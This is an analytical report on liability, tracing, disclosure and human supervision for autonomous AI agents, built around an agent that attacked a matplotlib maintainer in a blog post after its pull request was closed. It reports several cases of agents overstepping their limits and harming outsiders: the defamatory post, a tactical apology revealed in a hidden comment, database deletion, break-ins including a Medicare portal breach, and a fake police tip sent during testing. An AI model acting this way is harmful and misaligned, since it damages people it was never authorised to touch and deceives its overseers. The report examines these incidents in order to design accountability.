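American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the current Restatement of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. Coding agents fit this definition poorly. The harm they cause is rarely physical, many companies now use them, and ordinary care often prevents the harm. Five minutes' reading, for example, would probably have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeal court refused to hold the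 shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak from a railway tank car, largely because reasonable care could have prevented the leak.

Strict liability fits better when a model could help shut down a hospital or a power grid. For that reason, the Future of Life Institute's bill would declare frontier AI development ultra-hazardous, but only where catastrophic harm results. A legislature can do this without waiting for a judge to decide whether the existing legal tests apply.

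### Agents as defective products

Most of the new statutes follow the model of product liability, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. In practice, American courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to the test for negligence. For OpenClaw, the alternative might be an approval step for public posts.

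Courts used to doubt that software was a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a claim against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. Shambaugh's complaint is mostly about what the agent wrote. He could base a claim on the missing approval step instead, but product liability generally compensates bodily injury and property damage, so he would have the same difficulty recovering for harm to his reputation.

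### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It does not bind the United Kingdom.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, like the lift manufacturer in Matthias's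 example, remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Because victims rarely have the technical records, the directive helps them with proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
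- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes causation as well. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove it in some circumstances. A model provider might use this defence for a strange new failure. It would be harder to use when an agent writes something unfair about a person, because agents are already known to do this sometimes.

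The directive's limits on damage matter most here. Only a human being can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used by the victim exclusively for work, or loss of data not used by the victim for professional purposes. The recitals exclude purely financial loss as a ground for a claim.

It also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so the volunteers who write matplotlib are not strictly liable for the charts it produces. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the whole product, including the free part. But the exclusion also protects the makers of a free, open-source agent program if they supply it non-commercially.

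The attack on Shambaugh happened too early for the directive to apply, so the table covers hypothetical similar events in the EU in 2027, involving newly released products.

| Question | Attack on a maintainer's reputation | Deletion of a company's database, as at PocketOS | Deletion of a volunteer's private photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the victim claim? | Yes | No, because it is a company | Yes |
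| Does the damage count? | Only a medically recognised psychological injury | No, because the data are for business | Yes |
| Is there a manufacturer to sue? | The model provider, if anyone can identify it; perhaps not the framework provider | The makers of the agent and the model | The makers of the agent and the model, if commercial |
| Likely result | Usually no claim | No claim | A good claim, if the deletion shows a defect |

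The directive would therefore do little for someone in Shambaugh's position. He has described lost time and damage to his reputation, neither of which it covers. He also couldn't use it against the operator, who didn't manufacture or commercially supply anything. It would be more useful to someone whose computer an agent had wiped. In that case, it has an advantage over American law because manufacturers can't use their terms of service to exclude the liability, so Anysphere's $100 minimum would have no effect on the claim.

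The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have suited him better. It covered fault-based claims and left the recoverable kinds of damage largely to national law. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The presumption would have applied to a private, non-professional user only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. An operator who rewrites an agent's personality and sets its schedule might have met that test. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

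### The American bills

The break-ins of July 2026 prompted Congress to look at the intent requirement in the main American hacking law, the CFAA. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced the bill.

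The bill would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute. This standard is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, and a "should have known" test is unusual in a serious criminal offence.

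The test for operators is less clear. 葉 describes it as knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), which covered Hawley's plans just before the announcement, describes liability for "reckless deployment". The difference matters for an operator who never checks on the agent, because ignorance is a good defence under a knowledge test, but ignoring an obvious risk can be reckless. On either reading the bill concerns hacking, so it would not cover the attack on Shambaugh, but it could cover someone whose coding agent broke into a project's server.

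Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybercrime unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that even an amended CFAA might not help much, because hacking laws are supposed to treat all technologies the same way.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposal goes further. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the Act as making it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan released it on 7 October as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction. Of the American proposals, it in principle best fits the case of a maintainer harmed by a stranger's agent. But Shambaugh would still have to find out whose model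 wrote the post, and a rule that holds developers liable leaves open what the operator owes.

According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, an older bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. The victim would therefore normally sue the developer, and pursue the deployer if the developer could not be reached or could not pay. Deployers could also be liable for their own misuse or unauthorised modification of a system.

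None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Lawsuits in place of new rules

The Trump administration also says it favours liability, but as a reason not to pass new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, agrees that existing liability law would work better than regulation. There is a reasonable case for this. A regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, whereas a company that expects to pay for accidents can choose them using what it knows about its own models.

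Existing law does not do what Bessent described. Apart from product liability, it mostly makes creators pay only if they were careless or intended the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports similar doubts among other legal experts, who point to the lack of precedents on how careful AI companies have to be. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House also opposed penalising developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models, which narrows the liability it now relies on.

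Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a position between the two at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He thought the common law was flexible enough to handle many of these cases, but he still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm". It threatened unspecified consequences. Such a warning may influence large companies that want the government's goodwill, but it gives victims no grounds to sue.

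Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, lists independent testing of advanced systems and stronger consumer protection among their plans. Democrats may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. The report identified no specific bill. President Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Liability may be easier to agree on than testing, since Hawley has already backed two of the bills.

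### What insurers will cover

A standard American business policy covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One version removes cover for all three, and another removes it only for personal and advertising injury. A company with the narrower exclusion would be insured if bad advice from its AI injured a customer, but not if its agent libelled a volunteer.

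The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for certain management and professional policies that would remove coverage for practically any claim arising from the use or development of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

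Insurers can cope with large claims if the claims arrive separately. Suppose 10,000 operators each have a 1 per cent chance of a $20,000 claim in a year. The insurer expects 100 claims, costing $2 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never receive more than 130. But suppose all the agents run on one model, and once in a hundred years an update makes every agent misbehave, so that all 10,000 operators face a claim. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but the bad year costs $200 million, which would bankrupt an insurer that charged only enough to cover the average.

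The size of individual claims is also hard to predict. Air Canada had to pay $812.02 for its chatbot's mistake. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has claimed at least $110 million from Google over an AI summary that allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. With so few decided cases, insurers can't yet tell which amount is more typical.

Other companies sell insurance for AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started combining insurance with audits of agents against its own standard.

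Without audits, insurance can make operators less careful. In the illustrative figures, an agent causes $14,600 of expected harm a year if nobody reads its work and $3,650 if someone does. An insurer that can check whether the work is read can charge a careful operator $10,950 less, which more than covers the $7,300 that reading costs. An insurer that can't check charges careful and careless operators the same premium, so the careful operator recovers none of the $7,300.

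These products are for businesses. An individual who runs an agent at home would have to rely on home insurance, and a typical American policy covers only bodily injury and physical damage to property, which usually doesn't include deleted files. Policyholders are covered for libel only if they have bought an extra "personal injury" clause or a broader umbrella policy, and those usually exclude business activities and statements that the policyholder knew were false.

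If MJ Rathbun's operator had such cover, Shambaugh would have an incentive to claim that the operator carelessly let the agent publish, rather than that the operator ordered a false attack. The second claim is more serious, but an insurer could refuse to pay it, so the first would be more likely to produce money. The operator would have to tell the insurer who they were.

Few hobbyists would buy special insurance voluntarily. Even if serious harm were five times rarer than the figures above assume, a fair premium for a well-supervised agent would be $730 a year, and people with the fewest assets to lose have the least reason to pay it. Governments dealt with the same problem in motoring by making insurance compulsory. Some drivers ignore the law, so in Britain every motor insurer contributes to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A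 levy on model providers could pay for a similar fund. Such a fund would be the only arrangement discussed here that could compensate a maintainer without anyone first identifying the operator or the model, though its founders would have to decide whether to cover damage to reputation.

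## Disclosure, named humans and tracing an agent to its operator

A compensation fund could pay a victim who never learns whose agent did the harm, but every other remedy requires a defendant who can be named and located. In a March 2026 interview with Actuarial Review, Shambaugh said that a defamation claim might be possible in principle, "but you also have to know who to go after". By then the operator had published a long, unsigned account of the affair.

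### The trail back to the operator

MJ Rathbun's GitHub profile showed a human-sounding name, some crustacean emojis and a short biography about computational chemistry. According to madewithlove, a software company that wrote about the case, the account was two weeks old, gave no way to contact its operator and had nothing identifying it as a bot. Shambaugh, however, told Actuarial Review that he was lucky because the agent's website identified it as an agent. Both descriptions can be true if the profile looked human and the website linked from it did not. But Shambaugh also needed to know who operated the agent, and the website didn't include that information.

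In his second post, Shambaugh wrote that such attacks come with "zero traceability". That is slightly too strong, since he later described how a trace might go:

1. GitHub has the email address behind the account, and probably the internet addresses from which someone logged in.
2. The email company, in this case Google, may have a phone number, a recovery address and more internet addresses.
3. The internet provider or hosting company that controls those addresses can say which customer was using them, and often who paid.

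Billing records may also identify the operator. The operator rented a virtual server, so a hosting company probably has such records. Any model provider the operator paid has them as well, but nobody outside knows which providers to ask. OpenClaw's developers are unlikely to know who the operator is, because the program runs on the user's own machine. A false name, a prepaid card or a deleted log could end the search at any step.

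Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and demographic group. He kept them to himself because he did not think a witch hunt would help. That seems wise, since a crowd working from hints can easily pick the wrong person.

### How a court can unmask an account holder

American claimants usually sue "John Doe", a placeholder for the unknown defendant, and then ask the court for a subpoena ordering the platform to hand over its records. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts do not grant these requests automatically. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court set out a test that many courts have followed or adapted. The claimant must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements, and produce enough evidence to support each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the speaker's interest in anonymity against the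 strength of the case and the claimant's need for the name. GitHub and Google are both in California, where *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008) also requires initial evidence of libel.

Shambaugh might fail this test. He told Actuarial Review that he does not consider the post libellous, because the untrue parts were "not materially defaming". His opinion would not bind a judge, but the operator's lawyer would quote it. A victim can therefore have a real grievance, and good reason to want the operator identified to their community, but lack a legal claim strong enough to get the operator's name.

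Courts protect anonymous speakers so that people can say unpopular things without fear. This operator says the words were not theirs and that they had not read them, so a judge might give their anonymity less weight. But the protection might still apply, because readers also have an interest in hearing anonymous speech and the operator did set up the blog.

The federal Stored Communications Act lets an email or messaging company give a private litigant account records in response to a subpoena, but generally not the contents of messages. Shambaugh could get a name this way. He would have to sue the named person and demand the messages from them to find out whether the operator had sent the agent an instruction during those 59 hours.

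English courts can require someone mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to tell the victim who did it. The order is named after *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1974). The victim must show an arguable wrong and a genuine need for the information, and the order must be proportionate. In *Sheffield Wednesday v Hargreaves* (2007), a judge ordered a football fans' website to identify who had posted the more serious allegations, but refused for posts that were merely abusive or trivial. A court might also refuse an order over a post that called a maintainer insecure. An English claimant may also need an American court's help to get records from an American company.

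England and California both normally allow one year to sue for defamation, so a claim over the February 2026 post would have to start by February 2027. In California, suing an unnamed "Doe" defendant within that year can preserve the claim while the search for the operator continues. Shambaugh worries more broadly that a process lasting a couple of years is too slow when one person can run many agents.

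### What GitHub's terms require

GitHub's terms of service require a human to create each account and forbid bots from registering accounts. A person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, but must accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is ultimately responsible. If MJ Rathbun's operator created the agent's crabby-rathbun account, they accepted that responsibility. If the agent registered the account itself, the account violated the terms from the start.

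GitHub requires a working email address but not proof of identity, so it may be unable to identify the person who promised to take responsibility for an account. Because that promise is made to GitHub, Shambaugh could not enforce it, though he could cite GitHub's terms as evidence that the operator had accepted responsibility.

### What projects ask of contributors

Many projects have rewritten their rules because of AI. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project, which makes tools for building compilers, had managed without a formal policy on nuisance contributions until AI increased their number during 2025. The table compares LLVM's rules with those of matplotlib, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), NumPy (the numerical library whose function MJ Rathbun wanted to replace), Fedora (a version of Linux) and elementary,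 which makes another version of Linux and bans AI contributions.

| Project | Must contributors disclose AI use? | Who answers for the work? | May an agent submit by itself? | What can happen on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib (February 2026) | No express rule | The contributor, who must understand and explain the change | No | Rejection, a ban, or a report to GitHub |
| Linux kernel | Yes, if a tool made a meaningful part | The person who signs off | No; an AI may not sign off, or send in the bugs it finds | Rejection without detailed review |
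| LLVM | Yes, if the AI content is substantial | The contributor | No | A request for changes, then moderators can lock the discussion |
| Fedora | Yes, if a significant part is unchanged AI output | The contributor | No separate rule | A private complaint to the Fedora Council |
| NumPy | Yes | The submitter | No | Rejection |
| elementary | The question does not arise | The question does not arise | No | Rejection |

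Projects that accept AI help agree much more about who is responsible than about disclosure. LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. Brooks's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (2025) requires Fedora contributors to vouch for the quality, licensing and usefulness of what they submit. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

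Projects set different thresholds for disclosure. Fedora's, as Brooks words it, applies when a contributor takes a significant part of a contribution from a tool unchanged, so someone who edits the output heavily may have nothing to declare. Under silx's *Policy on generative AI*, which follows NumPy's, contributors should say which technology they used and for which part. elementary's *Generative AI Policy* bans AI-generated code, documentation, issues and artwork. A ban is simple to state, but it gives anyone who breaks it a reason to hide their use of AI.

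Some of these rules would have treated MJ Rathbun's pull request as Shambaugh did. NumPy's *AI Policy* does not allow agents to write and submit code autonomously. DevClass reported that LLVM also bans AI from "good first issue" tasks, for the same reason matplotlib gave.

But the rules mainly cover contributions, and the harm to Shambaugh came from a blog. NumPy's rule against letting AI speak for people in discussions with developers comes closest to covering this, but it applies only in the project's own forums. A person who signs off on a patch takes responsibility for it, but nobody has asked them to answer for what the same agent publishes about the reviewer.

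The penalties are weak too. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers and bars agents from its repositories, gives maintainers a standard reply asking for changes, clarification or human review. That works on people who want to stay welcome. A draft of Fedora's policy, circulated by Hrončok, sent suspected breaches to the Fedora Council in private tickets, which protects people from false public accusations of using AI. But an operator with a two-week-old account loses almost nothing if banned and can open another account the same day. The agent attacked Shambaugh after the project closed its pull request, which is the mildest sanction a project has.

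### Why Linux gave up its disclosure tag

The kernel project required contributors to disclose AI use in an "Assisted-by" line that named the tool and its model version. Under the project's rules, leaving the line out might impede acceptance. The developer Jeff Layton proposed scrapping the line in July 2026, in a message quoted by Pinchart (2026). He said that not everyone complied, that the line gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Corbet (2026), who looks after the kernel's documentation, circulated a milder change that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

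The shorter tag did not last long either. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported an October proposal to drop it. About 10 per cent of 18,533 changes to the forthcoming kernel version had the tag, but developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the rule and others ignored it. The kernel's current instructions for AI assistants no longer mention the tag.

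A little arithmetic shows why the tag was of so little use to reviewers. Let *t* be the share of changes with a tag and *a* the share that really involved AI. If nobody adds a tag falsely, the share of untagged changes that involved AI is

(*a* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

Nobody has measured *a*, the share of all changes that involved AI. If it was 50 per cent, only one AI user in five disclosed their use, and 44 per cent of untagged changes involved AI. A reviewer who saw no tag could then lower their estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent. If *a* was 20 per cent, half of AI users disclosed their use, and 11 per cent of untagged changes involved AI. A missing tag would then be more informative, but it still wouldn't guarantee that a change was made without AI.

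In one exchange on the kernel mailing list, a developer argued that the disclosure rule was impossible to enforce and penalised honest people, because anyone could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise. The kernel's guidelines give contributors some reason to fear this, since maintainers may give AI-generated work extra scrutiny or a lower priority, or refuse it outright. The reply was that maintainers will trust a contributor less after catching them hiding AI use. That is persuasive for someone who plans to contribute for years. The 10 per cent figure cannot show how reviewers treat disclosed work. To measure that, someone would have to give reviewers the same patches with and without the tag, assigned at random.

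Linux has kept disclosure in part. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still tells contributors to say which tools they used, on which parts, and how they tested the result. Another reviewer on the mailing list did not care about statistics but wanted to know how to review each patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that developers agreed to put this information in the cover letter, the note that introduces a set of patches. The critic objects that this will make it harder to tell whether AI introduced a particular defect. The kernel's mailing lists are archived, so people could still look it up with more work. Every change will still name the person who signed it off, which matters more for deciding who is responsible.

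### A human of record

In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion article in Undark, the intensive-care doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi proposes extending this idea from code to everything an agent does in public. His scheme, which he calls authorised agency, has four parts. An *authority envelope* sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. A *human of record* is a publicly named person who approved the envelope. *Interrupt authority* is that person's absolute right to pause or switch off the agent. An *answerability chain* lets others trace each action to whoever authorised it.

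An envelope for MJ Rathbun might have allowed it to open pull requests in a list of projects and answer technical questions about them, forbidden it to publish anything about a named person, and required it to stop when a maintainer closed a request. "The agent can use GitHub" would be far too vague. The operator already had the authority to interrupt the agent, but Shambaugh had no way to reach the operator, who used that authority only after about a week.

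Schiavi insists on a named individual because "the system" or "the team" cannot answer for anything. This "human of record" stays answerable even if the agent acts outside the limits set for it. Schiavi does not say whether being answerable means explaining, apologising or paying. Requiring payment would amount to strict liability for operators, with all the difficulties of that rule. Requiring the person to explain and put things right would be a more modest demand that a project could make now. Companies may also appoint a junior employee to take the blame, and naming someone does not show that they can supervise the agent.

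Schiavi criticizes proposals to make AI systems legal persons as "responsibility laundering." He argues that personhood would let people blame the agent, leaving everyone to deal with harms that are nobody's fault. An agent can produce an apology, but it cannot suffer a penalty or repair the damage. This argument is strong against personhood for agents that own nothing, but weaker against the kind of incorporation Weinstock has in mind, where the law could require the agent to hold money or insurance. The MJ Rathbun operator avoided responsibility without any change in the law, by staying anonymous.

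### How a technical identity for agents would work

Existing protocols let software verify that an agent exists and that it had technical permission to use a tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a victim also needs to know who is legally responsible for the agent, which these protocols cannot establish. A system that could establish this would need roughly five steps.

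1. The agent gets an identifier. In practice this is a pair of very large numbers, a private key that the agent's software keeps secret and a public key that anyone can see.
2. A registrar checks the identity of the person or company behind the agent, and issues a certificate that links them to the public key.
3. The agent's software signs each action. It combines the private key with the text of a post, say, to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if someone has changed a single letter.
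4. The software keeps a log of instructions, outputs and actions. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint, or hash, calculated from the new event and the previous fingerprint: *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ). Anyone who alters an old entry changes every later fingerprint.
5. If the agent misbehaves, the registrar revokes the certificate, and platforms that check it refuse the agent's next action.

An operator can still delete a log protected by a chain of fingerprints, or write a new one. Someone else therefore has to keep a copy of the log, or at least its latest fingerprint. A log kept only on MJ Rathbun's machine would have been lost with the machine. Revoking an agent's certificate can also fail to prevent harm if the platform checks certificates once a day and the agent needs only an hour to do the harm.

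With such a system, Shambaugh could have gone to the registrar for a name instead of following a chain of companies. But he still might not have known who decided to attack him. A signature proves only that someone or something used the key, and an operator who can use the agent's key can sign a post themselves. A log of the operator's messages would help, but a dishonest operator would have a reason to send the order to attack some other way.

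Blycha and colleagues propose going further, with a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person and software that checks each action against machine-readable legal rules before the agent takes it. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. The design is ambitious, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions. The first two steps above would help victims even if defamation law is never turned into software.

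### Privacy, pseudonyms and operators who ignore the rules

A public register of everyone who runs an agent would put some people at risk, because they contribute under a pseudonym to protect themselves from a hostile employer, a stalker or a government that watches them. The Linux kernel's general rules require a "known identity" and bar anonymous contributions, which still allows a pseudonym that other developers recognise. Someone with a ten-year-old pseudonym has a reputation to lose, even if a court could not easily find them.

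An agent's certificate could work like a car's number plate, which doesn't tell other drivers who owns the car but lets the authorities find out after an accident. The certificate would show that a registrar knows the operator, without giving the name, and the registrar could release the name only on a court order. A victim mostly needs to be able to get the name, although Schiavi wants it to be public. This compromise still creates a collection of identities that someone might steal or a government might demand. It also doesn't help a victim whose case is too weak for a court order, so the registrar should at least have to pass complaints on to the operator.

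Operators who ignore the rules are the harder problem. Shambaugh told Actuarial Review that the software behind his attacker is open source and can run on open models, so no central company can impose a check on everyone. An operator could give an agent a human name and leave out the certificate. To catch such operators, a platform would have to find out whether its other accounts belong to people, so a rule about agents could lead to identity checks for everybody, which would be a heavy burden for a volunteer project to place on its contributors.

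A project could instead restrict unidentified newcomers, for instance by limiting how many pull requests they can open, and lift the limits for known contributors and registered agents. This would not stop a determined harasser. It would mostly affect careless operators who mean no harm, which is how MJ Rathbun's operator describes themselves. Some careless operators would register, and some might watch an agent more closely once their name was attached to it.

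madewithlove would draw the line at whether an agent affects only its operator or other people too. It contrasts MJ Rathbun with an OpenClaw agent that helped its owner to buy a car in the same month, saving $4,200, while the owner stayed involved and closed the deal. The principle is sensible but the example is not as clean as it looks, because that agent was playing car dealers against each other, and they were outsiders too. A better test might be whether outsiders can reach a responsible person while the agent is dealing with them. The car dealers could, because the buyer had to turn up in the end.

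### What to disclose after harm

When an agent harms a stranger, its operator is often the only one who knows whose agent it was, and sometimes the only one who knows that anything happened. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". It was reasonable to say both, because until September the government could not check for itself that the effects were minor, look for stolen data or close the hole.

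Data protection law sets deadlines for reporting breaches, but they mostly bind the organisation that was broken into, not whoever ran the agent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that discovers a breach of the personal data it controls normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. Australia has a similar scheme without so short a deadline. These schemes only help if the victim notices the intrusion, and some victims of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July did not. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but these are mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

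The White House's Super Intelligence Force addressed the developers in October. Stanciuc reports that its statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, and quotes its warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. Immediate notice is the right standard for victims, who may need to change passwords or restore data that day. A full explanation can take longer, and a company that has to publish one at once will probably get some of it wrong. The warning also doesn't specify when the notification period starts. If it starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that rarely checks its agents' logs has more time than one that checks them daily. Companies that must report incidents should therefore also be required to check for them.

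Lawsuits may add some pressure. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company lacked adequate safeguards and monitoring and made misleading public statements about safety.

None of this applies to a hobbyist whose agent has attacked a volunteer. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to contact Shambaugh and the matplotlib maintainers promptly, give them a way to reply, and correct or remove the post. Any correction would have had to appear on the same page as the attack, because some readers saw only that page.

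The agent apologised in a separate post, but an agent's apology is no sign that any person accepts responsibility or will prevent a second attack. madewithlove found a hidden GitHub comment in which the agent wrote that "showing instability won't further help" and planned a big blog post to ask for forgiveness. The company concludes that the apology was a tactic. A model's written reasons are uncertain evidence of what produced its behaviour, but whether the company is right hardly matters to the victim.

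If the operator does nothing, the victim can turn to the host. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows of such content and does not act promptly can lose its protection from liability. American hosts have more freedom to leave a post up. Removing everything can hurt the victim, because the post and the account's history are evidence, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account. A host can hide a post and keep a copy with its date and account records, which a court can later order it to produce.

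## How much supervision is enough, and does it work?

Supervision is supposed to prevent harm, while prompt disclosure limits the damage after an agent has harmed someone. People use "a human in the loop" to mean anything from approving every command to skimming a log at the weekend. These arrangements take very different amounts of the operator's time and prevent different kinds of harm.

### Four levels of supervision

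Under the strictest arrangement, the agent waits for a person to approve every step. A less strict one requires approval only for risky steps, such as publishing or deleting. Under monitoring, the agent works without waiting for approval while a person, or software that can alert one, watches and can stop it. Under later review, someone reads the record of what the agent did.

The illustrative figures for a single agent give a rough idea of the costs. The agent's 20 posts and comments a day cause an expected loss of $40, and a careful reader whose time is worth $30 an hour catches three-quarters of the harmful ones. Suppose the agent also takes 180 private steps a day, such as editing files and running tests, and each takes ten seconds to approve. Suppose too that one post in a hundred criticises a named person, that these include all the harmful posts, and that each takes five minutes to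 read.

| Level | Operator's time and cost per day | What it can still prevent | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every act | 70 minutes, $35 | Any harm the operator recognises | Whatever a tired operator approves |
| Approval of risky acts | About 1 minute, $0.50 | Harm from the kinds of act on the list | Harm from acts nobody thought to list |
| Monitoring by a person | Up to 24 hours, $720 | Harm that builds up over several steps | Anything the agent finishes before someone reacts |
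| Review afterwards | Perhaps 10 minutes, $5 | Repeats, and harm that continues until someone removes its source | The original harm |

Requiring approval for every act may be less safe than requiring it for only some. If 200 requests a day tire the operator so much that they catch only half of the harmful posts, they spend $35 to prevent $20 of expected loss. Approving only the posts that criticise a named person prevents $30 of loss for 50 cents. Even if the software that picks out those posts misses a fifth of them, this approach still prevents $24 of loss. Selective approval works only if the operator lists the right acts. A list that covered only public posts would not have saved PocketOS's database.

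Whether monitoring works depends on how quickly the agent acts. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, searched his history and wrote a long essay before it published anything, so a person watching could have stepped in. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left little time to intervene. Cost is also a limit, since watching MJ Rathbun for all 59 hours of its run would have cost $1,770 at $30 an hour. In practice, monitoring mostly means software that alerts a person, who then has to be awake and willing to act. MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the angry reactions but left the post online.

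### Matching supervision to the action

The right level of supervision depends mainly on whether the operator can undo the action and whether it affects people who did not choose to deal with the agent.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Effect on outsiders | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting code in the agent's own copy | Yes | None, if the agent has no access to live systems | Review afterwards |
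| Opening a pull request | Only partly, because a maintainer may already have read it | Uses up a maintainer's time | The operator reads and approves each one |
| Replying to a maintainer | Only partly, because GitHub may already have emailed the reply | Uses up time, and may mislead or insult | Approval, except perhaps for short technical answers where the project allows them |
| Publishing about a named person | No, because readers remember it and may copy it | Can damage a reputation | Approval of the full text, or no permission to publish at all |
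| Releasing a package | Rarely, because other computers may install it within minutes | Can run harmful code on many machines | Approval by a person who alone holds the release password |

Opening a pull request is the hardest case for deciding whether an agent needs approval beforehand. It does little damage and the operator can close it in a second, so review afterwards would be enough if reversibility were the only concern. But maintainers can't get back the time they spend reading it, which is a reason to require approval. Projects such as LLVM already require a person to read the work before it is submitted.

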